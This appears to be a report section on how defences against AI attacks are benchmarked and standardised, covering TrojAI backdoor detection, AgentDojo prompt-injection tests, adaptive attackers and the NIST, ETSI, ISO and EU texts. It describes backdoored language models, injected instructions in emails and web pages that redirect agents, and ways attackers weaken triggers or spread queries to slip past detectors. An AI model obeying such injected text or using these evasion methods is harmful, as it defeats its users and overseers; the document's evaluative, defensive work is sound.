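In *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a "lack of reliable benchmarks" for defences against both evasion and poisoning. They write that results are "routinely incomparable" because researchers start from different assumptions and use different methods.

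Vassilev and colleagues advise researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and acknowledge that this is difficult and slow. Many new defences therefore look powerful until somebody tries an attack that the designers hadn't foreseen. They also want researchers to measure robustness together with accuracy and other properties, although this can leave no clear winner when each defence is better on a different measure, as with detectors A and B.

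The taxonomy lists several public benchmarks for generative AI. Most test whether a model can be prompted into answering harmful requests, and one, AgentDojo, tests agents against prompt injection. None of the benchmarks measures whether a detector can find poisoned examples in training data, which is the problem behind Microsoft's third claim.

### RobustBench and OpenOOD

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist small alterations to images. It evaluates them with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that search for harmful alterations tailored to each model. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls *RobustBench* the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but points out that it lists only robust models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy models lose on unaltered images when they are made robust. *VanillaBench* added ordinary models for comparison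 and found that this loss had shrunk over the years but was still substantial, especially on harder image collections.

RobustBench ranks classifiers, so it doesn't show which detector is best. Tramèr used two hypothetical claims to illustrate the effect of having no similar benchmark for detectors. The first is that a classifier labels 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly even when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Experts would doubt this immediately, because the highest known figure was about 79%. The second is that a detector achieves 90% against changes of up to 8 steps. By his theorem, the two claims are equally surprising if one ignores computing time, but the second is harder to judge because no detector has survived long enough to serve as a baseline.

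OpenOOD tests detectors only on unusual inputs. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The detectors had to pick out images from other categories. The benchmark labels these images "near" or "far" depending on how hard they are to recognise as foreign. No method performed best on every dataset.

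Careless choices of data had made some earlier tests too easy. In OpenOOD's first version, the foreign images available for training included categories that also appeared in the test, so a detector could learn to recognise categories it was supposed to flag as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues separated the categories. They also set aside other images for choosing a detector's settings, which some researchers had done using the test images.

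A harder version of the test also includes benign anomalies. A blurry photograph of a dog may look unlike the training photographs, but it still shows a dog, and a good system should recognise it as one. The detector must accept blurry dogs and reject foreign objects. This version is one of the few benchmarks that penalise a detector for treating every unusual input as a problem, and all current methods performed much worse on it than on the standard test.

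OpenOOD takes its foreign images from public collections, so none of them are attempts to fool the detector. Its definition of "out of distribution" also requires familiar and foreign inputs to have essentially no overlap (a total variation distance of 1), so a thief's copy of a real invoice wouldn't qualify.

The benchmark's measures are better suited to its own purpose than to security. Besides AUROC, Zhang and colleagues report the false positive rate at which a detector catches 95% of foreign images. Detector B does better on that measure, with a rate of 9.5% against detector A's 50%, although A catches 90 times as many attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged inputs that are foreign. One of the ImageNet tests uses 45,000 familiar images and 49,000 foreign ones from a single collection,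 so about half of the inputs are foreign. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, a much smaller share of the same detector's alerts would be correct.

### TrojAI

TrojAI is the closest thing to a common test for backdoors. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

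In each round, each competing team built a detector that examined a trained model and estimated the probability that it contained a backdoor, which the programme calls a trojan. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. NIST gave the teams some models to practise on and ran their detectors on hidden ones, using machines without a network connection. Nobody could inspect the test models by hand or adjust a detector while it was running.

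The organisers first scored programs by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the program gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Suppose a program always reports a probability of 1% or 99% and is right nine times out of ten. Its cross-entropy is 0.47. Changing these outputs to 10% and 90% improves the score to 0.33, though the program detects exactly the same backdoors. Teams spent a lot of time on such adjustments, and the organisers eventually had to switch to AUROC, which depends only on how the models are ranked.

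AUROC doesn't give a buyer a threshold for flagging models, and most of the rounds were too small to supply a reliable one. The largest hidden test set had 504 models. If half were clean, each false alarm added 0.4 percentage points to the false positive rate. One test of language models had only 12 models. If six were clean, a detector that flagged none of them could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 39%, at 95% confidence. Real collections of models are also unlikely to be half backdoored.

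Throughout the programme, detectors raised false alarms on models that had no planted backdoor. Some of these models were badly trained. Others had what Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", weaknesses that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may learn to rely on the grass. To limit the false alarms, the organisers made their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. This made the rounds a cleaner test of backdoor detection, but it also removed some of the flawed models without backdoors that a buyer would come across.

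Weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, and is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method, though it takes much more computation. Neither approach transferred easily from images to language.

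Detectors often didn't transfer even between similar rounds. One team's programs did well in the fourth round, which used image classifiers, but poorly on the image classifiers from the two rounds before it. Another team's programs became more general with each round. Small differences in how the organisers planted a backdoor also affected the results. In one experiment on language models, probes that had learned from examples of the trigger reached an average AUROC of 0.998 when the attacker's chosen response had come directly after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it had come at a random later point. Testing only one of these types would have given a misleading result.

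A detector with a perfect score may not do as well on less reliable backdoors. In the test of language models with 12 hidden models, four teams achieved an AUROC of 1.0. Backdoors in the official test had to work at least 95% of the time, so the organisers later tried the four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing, though twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. In an earlier round on question answering, the median drop in AUROC with weaker backdoors was less than 0.05. Still, an attacker could accept a backdoor that works less often to try to avoid detection.

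TrojAI has ended, and its final report is dated January 2026. Its public datasets remain available, but they don't cover AI agents or the largest language models, for which Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete. The programme mainly tested finished models. It did only limited work on finding poisoned examples in training data, and it left most study of attackers who adapt their triggers to the detector for future research.

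### Armory and AgentDojo

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, took another approach in its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The programme produced Armory, a software test bed that runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence on a chosen dataset. A second laboratory can repeat the experiment with the same settings, which removes accidental differences between laboratories. However, researchers still choose the attack, and repeating a weak attack does not make it a better test of the defence.

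For prompt injection, many researchers use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and the messaging service Slack. An AI agent gets a task from its user, such as paying a bill, and uses software tools to carry it out. Some of the emails, files or web pages it reads contain an attacker's instructions. The original version paired 97 user tasks with the attackers' goals for the same setting to make 629 test cases.

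Ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal, for example whether money reached the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might also deceive the judge.

The benchmark therefore measures a detector by its effect on the whole agent. In the first experiments, attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best agents, and adding an attack detector reduced this to 8%. False alarms show up only indirectly, when the agent no longer completes a task. They are hard to isolate because the agents of 2024 failed more than a third of the tasks even without an attack. The benchmark also has only 97 harmless tasks, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have an actual false positive rate of about 3%. This makes the benchmark far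 too small to test detectors for a service that needs a rate of 0.1% or lower.

A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with recognising attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that less capable agents were often harder to attack, possibly because they failed at the attacker's task too. *AutoDojo* (2026) mentions that on a newer benchmark, agents using a defence called CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero with every model tested, but also completed none of the users' tasks. CaMeL needs detailed policies for each setting, so the result may reflect missing policies rather than a flaw in its design.

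That newer benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026), responds to the simplicity of AgentDojo, where a typical task takes only about three steps. It has 60 longer tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, daily life and the programming site GitHub. According to *PI-Hunter* (2026), the defences tested on AgentDyn include two dedicated detectors, PIGuard and PromptGuard2. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that AgentDyn's tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties. An agent may need to follow these instructions, so a detector that flags every instruction outside the user's message will interrupt legitimate work. Because the instructions resemble attacks in form but not in purpose, they are a useful test of Microsoft's first claim.

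AgentDojo is still in use, in more than one version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, compared with the original 629, so comparisons between papers have to account for the version. *SecPO* (October 2026) specifies version 1.2.1, the exact defence and the standard attack. It also runs adaptive attacks and tries each candidate injection in a fresh copy of the environment.

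### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed benchmark contains a limited set of attacks, and a real attacker can choose from that set or invent something else. For a given defence, therefore,

success rate of the best possible attack ≥ success rate of the best attack in the benchmark

A defence can have a low attack success rate in the benchmark and still be weak, although a high rate does prove weakness. AgentDojo's standard attack inserts an "important message" with instructions for the agent to do the attacker's task first. A filter that blocked this exact wording would stop the attack but not a paraphrase of it. Debenedetti and colleagues make the same argument, and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks and defences.

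Hidden tests like those of TrojAI prevent a detector's designer from memorising the answers. But the organisers created the backdoored models before they received the detectors, whereas a real attacker may be able to study a detector before creating a backdoor.

The alternative is to standardise the test conditions and let attackers design their own attacks. A laboratory could give every attacker full knowledge of the detector, 1,000 attempts per goal and the same computing budget. It would then measure each detector's detection rate with the false positive rate set at 0.1% on the same harmless data. Detectors tested this way would be much easier to compare than detectors tested on the same outdated list of attacks.

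The scoring would need rules too. AgentDojo can count a test case as a success for the attacker if any attack in a collection succeeds. Suppose three attacks each succeed in 10% of cases. An attacker who can use all three succeeds in 10% of cases if the attacks work on the same cases, but in 30% if they work on entirely different ones. The average over the attacks would be 10% in both situations.

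Even under good rules, a test's result depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. Carlini and Wagner needed two tailored attacks to defeat the most resistant detector they tested. The first failed, but it would have met the requirements of a test that specified only the attacker's knowledge. Independent attackers who are rewarded for success are more likely to keep trying than designers testing their own work, but they cost more, and two groups may still differ in ability.

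Shared rules for adaptive testing can make detectors comparable, but they can't guarantee that a detector will withstand every attack. Most buyers would still find a more modest result useful, such as evidence that skilled attackers failed to beat a detector in 1,000 attempts while it flagged one in 1,000 harmless inputs. Current shared tests rarely give results in that form.

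## Official standards, guidance and law

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, partly because the field had no standard ways to detect or mitigate it. Standards bodies and governments have since published several texts on attacks against AI systems, and more are in draft. Whether these texts fill the gap depends on what a standard should provide.

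An official document can supply four things. Shared terms ensure that two people who write "poisoning" mean the same attack. A required process obliges an organisation to do something, such as assess the risk of poisoning, but leaves the method open. A specified control is a particular protection, such as a program that compares each training file with its recorded hash. A measurable level of detection sets how well the protection must work, such as catching 90% of an agreed set of attacks while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. The on-by-default protections that Andrew Marshall wanted would need specified controls, while a company choosing between two detectors would benefit most from a measurable level.

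The texts also differ in force. A law binds everyone it covers. Guidance is only advice, and companies can usually ignore a technical standard too, unless a contract or law requires them to follow it. Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to comply, and "should" marks a recommendation.

### Shared terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides the most detailed vocabulary for attacks against AI. It first published its voluntary guidelines in January 2024 and finalised the current edition, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, in March 2025. The taxonomy gives each kind of attack a code, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning, NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. Organisations such as a hospital and its software supplier can use these codes in incident reports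 to refer to the same kind of attack.

The codes cover only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that happen without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy, so there is no code for a model that mishandles a benign anomaly. An analyst has to determine whether somebody caused an error before choosing a code.

Security staff also use public catalogues from two non-profit organisations. MITRE, which does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems with numbered countermeasures. Some entries describe demonstrations by researchers. In one, researchers trained a copy of the model behind the security company Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned from the copy to evade the filter. OWASP, which works on software security, publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, and the AI Exchange, a longer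 collection of threats and controls.

Neither catalogue is mandatory, but official texts refer to both. For example, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft guidance document for NIST, lists the numbers of ATLAS countermeasures and the names of OWASP entries next to its own advice, so readers can tell when the documents cover the same problem. A catalogue entry shows that experts consider a countermeasure worth knowing about, but it doesn't set a level of performance that a detector must reach.

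Despite these cross-references, the standards define data poisoning differently. The European standards body ETSI defines it as putting malicious data into training datasets. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft from two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, also includes putting malicious data where a finished system looks it up while working. Suppose a company's chatbot answers customers by searching internal documents, and an attacker plants a false refund policy among them. This is data poisoning under CEN and CENELEC's definition but not under ETSI's, so two companies with identical incidents could report different numbers of poisoning attacks.

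The term "adversarial example" has a similar problem. CEN and CENELEC use it only for an input that differs slightly from a typical or expected one. A fraudulent email written from scratch would not count, though it might fall under their broader term "model evasion", which covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The NIST project that includes the draft by Megas and colleagues is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. Earlier documents keep their old titles, so anyone looking for the guidance needs to know both terms.

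### NIST's assessment of detection

Vassilev and colleagues define attacks and describe countermeasures and their limits. They are pessimistic about detecting evasion. They write that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a defence against them, citing Carlini and Wagner's experiments and Tramèr's theorem.

Vassilev and colleagues name three approaches that have held up against strong attacks. Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Randomised smoothing repeatedly adds random noise to an input and returns the model's most frequent answer. Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that changes within a set limit can't alter the answer. All three aim to make the model answer correctly despite an attack, so none of them alerts an operator to one. They also require more computation and usually reduce accuracy on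 ordinary inputs, and formal verification doesn't scale well to large models. Vassilev and colleagues regard resisting evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem.

How detectable they consider poisoning depends on the attacker's aim. An attack that makes the whole model worse is usually detectable, because accuracy and other routine measures fall. They still prefer to stop such an attack before training, and list data sanitisation as one way to do so. This method assumes that poisoned examples are "typically different than regular training samples", much as Microsoft's 2019 guidance assumes that poison consists of outliers. Koh and colleagues showed how an attacker can choose poisoned examples that violate this assumption.

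Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on a few chosen inputs as "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for attacks on one subgroup of the data. To reduce the risk, they suggest restricting access to training data, sanitising it, and keeping records of its provenance and integrity. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because it depends too much on how an organisation uses the system.

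NIST could hardly prescribe a detector after publishing this assessment. The taxonomy responds well to the complaint that engineers lacked a common description of the attacks and countermeasures. It also raises many questions that anyone selling a detector of adversarial examples would need to answer.

### NIST's drafts for practitioners

NIST is working on two sets of documents that are closer to instructions. The draft by Megas and colleagues applies the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's voluntary list of security outcomes for organisations of any kind, to AI. For each outcome, it adds considerations specific to AI and proposes a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 3.

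The draft gives logging priority 1 and recommends that organisations record new kinds of information about AI systems, including "detection thresholds and other inference time parameters". For example, if a fraud filter misses an attack on Tuesday, investigators may see from the log that an engineer raised the threshold from 3 to 4 on Monday. They would then know that the filter might have caught the attack at the old threshold. Without that entry, they could wrongly conclude that the attack looked normal. Such records would help with the "illegible" systems that security staff described to Siva Kumar and colleagues. But the organisation still chooses the threshold, and the draft gives no advice at this point on what it should be.

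Monitoring AI traffic separately from other network traffic has priority 2. It is meant to let staff see quickly whether a person or an AI system set off a harmful event. Identifying the source does not establish whether the event was malicious, since an AI agent can do damage on an attacker's instructions or through an ordinary mistake.

Megas and colleagues recommend keeping protected and tested backups of clean training data and validated models to recover from poisoning. They also note that restoring an earlier model won't remove a flaw it shares with the current one, and that building a model without the flaw may be difficult.

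Megas and colleagues published the draft on 16 December 2025, and NIST accepted comments until 30 January 2026. NIST held three working sessions on the project in April and May 2026. The project page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", so the advice on thresholds and logs may change.

The other documents are control overlays. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers areas such as access rights, backups and monitoring. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. In an outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) uses the example of a model that screens job applicants' CVs and learns from the results of interviews and hires. This example illustrates the problem of untrusted data well, because strangers supply the inputs, some of which may later become training data. Grosse and colleagues had already heard of job seekers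 who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances.

The outline's control on system monitoring comes closest to a standard for detection. It calls for automated methods that "identify attempts to subvert the model (i.e., poisoning, evasion)" and alert the appropriate staff. To satisfy it literally, a program would have to recognise that someone intended to subvert the model, not just that an input such as a CV was unusual. The outline doesn't specify how to do this, and alerts follow "organization-defined prioritizations and thresholds".

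Under a control on denial-of-service protection, activity outside known limits is a possible sign of an attack and should lead to notifications and an incident response. In the recruitment example, a university careers fair could cause a burst of applications in a format the system has rarely processed. An organisation that followed the outline would then investigate a benign anomaly. That may be sensible if the investigation takes five minutes, but not if the system rejects the applications in the meantime.

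Under another control, organisations are expected to deploy a model only if it meets their own quality metrics, which can include acceptable levels of trust in the training data. Depending on how strict the organisation is, these metrics could be a demanding test for poisoning or one that any model passes.

The outline's monitoring control mentions poisoning and evasion, but the only attack code attached to it is NISTAML.031, the taxonomy's code for copying a model by querying it. NIST warns that the list of controls is incomplete and names others it may add, including checks on provenance and on the validity of inputs. It planned to issue a full draft for comment by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allow. On 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the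 January outline as the latest draft.

NIST intends to publish the completed overlays in several data formats. This would give controls something similar to the common written format that Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted for detection rules. An analyst could load the list of controls into a program, but would still have to write the rule that decides which CV to flag. NIST says organisations will be free to use "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

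### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI adopted EN 304 223, a European standard for AI cyber security, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to a British government code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

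ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles, covering a system from its design to its disposal. The choice between "shall" and "should" determines how much the provisions on detection demand:

| What the organisation has to do | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Log system and user actions | shall |
| Check and sanitise data and inputs, and do so again when revising a model after user feedback or continuous learning | shall |
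| Document where public training data came from, how the developer obtained it and how the model uses it | shall |
| Record at least the source of the data, such as the web address, and the time of collection | should |
| Analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour | should |
| Monitor a model's performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security | should |
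| Monitor a system's internal states where this would help against threats | should |

A company can therefore meet the logging requirement without analysing the logs for attacks. The logs would still be useful after someone had discovered a problem another way. But none of the 21 practitioners interviewed by Mink and colleagues reported monitoring their models for attacks.

The requirement to repeat the checks after user feedback or continuous learning is stronger, because it directly addresses the retraining loop behind Microsoft's second claim, in which a system learns from data it accepted earlier. However, ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove "errors, inconsistencies and malicious content", and gives no test for whether a cleaning method works. A program that deletes empty fields and duplicate records sanitises data in some sense, but it would let through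 45 correctly formatted Finnish emails with false labels.

The definition also groups honest errors with malicious content. This is often reasonable for cleaning data, since a wrong label harms the model whoever wrote it. The definition does not cover unusual but correct examples, which a developer should keep. ETSI's provisions set no limit on how much legitimate data a sanitisation program may delete.

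ETSI notes that developers are likely to discover poison in public data only after training, "if at all", which is why it calls for records of where data came from. Suppose a researcher reports that a web page carried poisoned text from 3 to 5 March. A developer who collected the page on 10 February can rule it out, and one who collected it on 4 March knows which document to remove. Without the times, both would have to treat their copies as suspect. The records help only with poison that somebody has found, and noting the time is a recommendation ("should"), not a requirement.

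Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they make available, so that others can check that the components are authentic. This is one of the few provisions that specify a control precisely enough for an outsider to test, in this case by comparing a file's hash with the published one.

For services that outsiders can query, the standard requires controls against attacks made through those queries. It gives a limit on the query rate as an example but doesn't specify a number. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent evasion attacks often need fewer than 1,000 queries, even when the attacker knows nothing about the model's design. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, a 1,000-query attack would take ten days from one account or one day from ten accounts.

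Its most ambitious provision requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. A system that handled all of these safely wouldn't need to tell malicious inputs from unusual but harmless ones. Nobody knows how to build such a system for most uses, so an assessor has to decide how much resistance is enough. A separate ETSI document gives guidance on assessing conformity.

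ETSI's standard has no legal force of its own, and the Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation for it. However, a government department could make compliance a condition of buying AI software. Suppliers would then have to meet the provisions that use the word "shall" to sell to that department.

### An international standard on threats to AI

The newest published text is ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission issued it on 14 October 2026, after work that began in 2022. According to its scope, the standard aims to help organisations understand the consequences of threats specific to AI, with "descriptions of how to detect and mitigate such threats". It applies to organisations of every size that develop or use AI systems.

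An international standard now describes ways to detect attacks on AI, which, taken literally, ends the situation that Marshall and colleagues described. Its stated aim, however, is to provide information. A small company can use it to learn what kinds of checks exist and ask a supplier about them, but the standard does not require the supplier to use any particular check or establish how many attacks a check catches.

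The standard may help more with shared terminology. CEN and CENELEC based their definition of data poisoning on a draft of it. If they and ETSI adopted the international wording in later editions, the refund policy in the chatbot example would at least have the same classification across Europe.

### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires security against these attacks only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used for hiring and for judging whether people are creditworthy. A firm's spam filter and the oil company's trading model in Marshall's story would normally fall outside this category.

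Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. They must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

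The words "where appropriate" let a provider leave out measures that make little sense for its system. For example, a daily check for poisoned data is less necessary for a model that a bank trains once on its own records than for a CV screener that learns from applications every week. A provider could also use these words to argue that an expensive detector isn't appropriate. The provider decides first, but a regulator or court may later disagree, and the article contains no detection rate that could settle the dispute.

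The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also unclear. The labellers Grosse and colleagues heard about worked for a partner firm and had permission to label the data they sabotaged. A regulator could argue that nobody had authorised them to damage the model, but a provider could reply that they were authorised contributors and that the problem was data quality. The phrase is a much better fit for a stranger who plants text on a web page.

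Article 15 requires providers to state their system's level of accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions for use. Providers have no equivalent duty to publish the share of attacks that their detectors catch. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness.

The high-risk duties, including the Article 15(5) duty to check for poisoned data, do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Without the amendment, providers of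 recruitment systems would have had to comply 16 months sooner, from 2 August 2026.

### The draft European standard for the AI Act

The details are supposed to come from the CEN and CENELEC draft, prEN 18282. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the corresponding duties. Following the standard will remain voluntary, but providers that don't will have to demonstrate compliance in their own way. The draft could therefore have more influence than ETSI's standard, although it covers only AI-specific cybersecurity and leaves ordinary computer security to other standards.

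CEN and CENELEC opened the draft to public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026. According to its cover, nobody may refer to it as a European Standard yet. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards that lets a draft skip the formal vote if it gets a positive result at this stage. Any comments are then held for the next version. If the procedure applies here, a weak test for poisoning might be published even if an expert found the weakness during the consultation.

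The CEN and CENELEC draft follows the structure of Article 15(5). For data poisoning, poisoned components and evasion, it has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It defines detection as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, based on monitoring, the behaviour of the system, the characteristics of the data or "deviations from expected operation". Both an anomaly detector and a classifier trained on known attacks would fit this definition.

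The more unusual part, on testing, includes clauses on resistance to poisoning, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. Many detectors have failed against adaptive attacks, so a standard that required providers to state what their test attackers knew would remove one common way of making a detector look better than it is.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. Such criteria need not include a measurable level of detection, which the other texts lack. For example, a criterion could be whether a provider tested its detector against attackers who knew how it worked, and the provider could meet it even if the detector failed the test.

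In one of the draft's principles, CEN and CENELEC write that techniques "cannot be equally mature or available for all AI system types and contexts". If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. A company with an unusual kind of data might need this exception, but another might use it to avoid the cost of a good detector, and a regulator would have only the written justification to judge by.

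A separate draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging. As with ETSI, keeping logs is different from analysing them, so the cybersecurity standard will have to require someone to check the logs for attacks.

### What each text supplies

The table compares the texts by the four things a standard can supply. "Advised" means an organisation may disregard the process even if it uses the rest of the document.

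| Text | Status and force | Shared terms | Required processes | Specified controls | Measurable level of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues | Final, March 2025; voluntary | Yes, with codes | No | A choice of countermeasures | No |
| Profile by Megas and colleagues | Preliminary draft, December 2025; voluntary | Partly | Advised | Examples | No; organisations log their own thresholds |
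| Control overlays by NIST | Outline, January 2026; voluntary | Uses the taxonomy's codes | Advised | Yes, but incomplete | No; organisations set their own thresholds |
| MITRE ATLAS | Public catalogue; voluntary | Yes | No | A choice of countermeasures | No |
| OWASP lists | Public catalogues; voluntary | Yes | No | A choice of controls | No |
| EN 304 223 by ETSI | Final, December 2025; voluntary | Yes | Yes, if a company claims to comply | A few, such as published hashes | No |
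| ISO/IEC 27090 by ISO/IEC | Published October 2026; information | Yes | None in its scope | Describes detection and mitigation | None in its scope |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Law; applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Names the attacks | Yes, for high-risk systems | Kinds of measures, "where appropriate" | No |
| prEN 18282 by CEN and CENELEC | Draft, May 2026; voluntary when final | Yes | Yes, if a provider claims to comply | Measures for each kind of attack | Promises "objective criteria" |

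Engineers who need to protect a model from poisoning now have shared names for the attacks, lists of countermeasures and a European standard with required processes. If "standard" means any of these, Marshall and colleagues' statement is out of date. It is still largely true of detection products, because an engineer can comply with ETSI's standard using almost any detector, including a bad one. The practitioners who told Mink and colleagues that they lacked product-ready defences would still have to find or build them.

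### The case for fixed detection thresholds

A fixed threshold would require every detector of a certain kind to catch at least a given share of attacks without exceeding a given false positive rate. Its main advantage is that it would separate good detectors from useless ones. Suppose two companies sell software that screens CVs, and both log user actions, sanitise their data and analyse the results. One company's software catches 80% of manipulated applications and the other's catches 5%. ETSI's provisions don't distinguish between them, and both companies may give a certificate to a buyer who asks for one.

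An economic argument also supports official standards. A company that sets its own detection threshold loses staff time and customers to false alarms, while the harm from a missed attack often falls on other people, such as an honest applicant who loses a job to someone who manipulated the system. The company therefore has a reason to prefer a looser detector than the public would choose. Regulators limit pollution to address much the same problem.

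A threshold could also protect harmless users. If a standard capped the false positive rate separately for harmless but unusual inputs, a company couldn't reach a high detection rate simply by rejecting every CV in an unfamiliar format. A single cap on all harmless inputs would be much weaker, because if 1% of harmless applications are unusual, a system could reject all of them and still have a false positive rate of only 1%.

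### The case against them

The same limit on false positives can be too strict for one system and too lax for another. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a chatbot that receives ten million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. A CV screener that receives 200 harmless applications a day would wrongly flag one every five days, which a person could easily review. Vassilev and colleagues give a similar reason for not recommending an acceptable level of risk, which they call "highly contextual". A small provider might also struggle to prove that it complied, because the CV screener would need 50 days to collect 10,000 harmless applications for a test.

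A detection rate for poisoned data doesn't by itself show whether a model is safe. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, the success of a simple backdoor depended on how many poisoned documents reached the model, so an attacker could respond to a stricter standard by planting more.

Attackers can also adapt faster than committees can update standards. A threshold needs a set of test attacks, and once the set is public, attackers can look for methods outside it while vendors tune their detectors to pass. ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to produce. Under the accelerated European procedure, even a flaw pointed out before publication may not be fixed until the next version. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, by comparison, one revised attack defeated the most resistant detector.

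Researchers also don't yet agree on common tests, and Tramèr found that the results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors were better than anyone knew how to achieve. If a committee set the threshold at those claimed results, honest laboratories would fail every product, and vendors would look for a laboratory that used weaker attacks. If it set the threshold low enough for existing detectors to pass against skilled attackers, the certificate could give buyers confidence in products that stop very little.

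### Standard measurements without a universal threshold

These objections apply more strongly to a single number for all systems than to a common way of measuring. A standard could require each provider to report its detection rate at a stated false positive rate, with separate figures for ordinary and unusual harmless inputs. It could also require the provider to describe what the test attackers knew and how many attempts they had. The provider or its customer would then choose the level. The AI Act already takes this approach to accuracy. Such rules would fit naturally in the CEN and CENELEC draft's clauses on attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria.

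Attackers adapt, so a figure reported last year may no longer hold. A standard could require providers to repeat the test after a major change to the model or the discovery of a new kind of attack. ETSI already recommends new security tests after major updates. The cost would burden small companies, although several could share a test, or a supplier could publish one result for all its customers.

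Fixed levels are already practical for some narrower checks. A standard can require a program to reject every file that doesn't match its recorded hash, because a laboratory can alter any number of files and count how many the program accepts. A standard can also require a service to cut off an account at a set number of queries. Both requirements would make attacks harder, and a company could meet them without working out what any sender intended.
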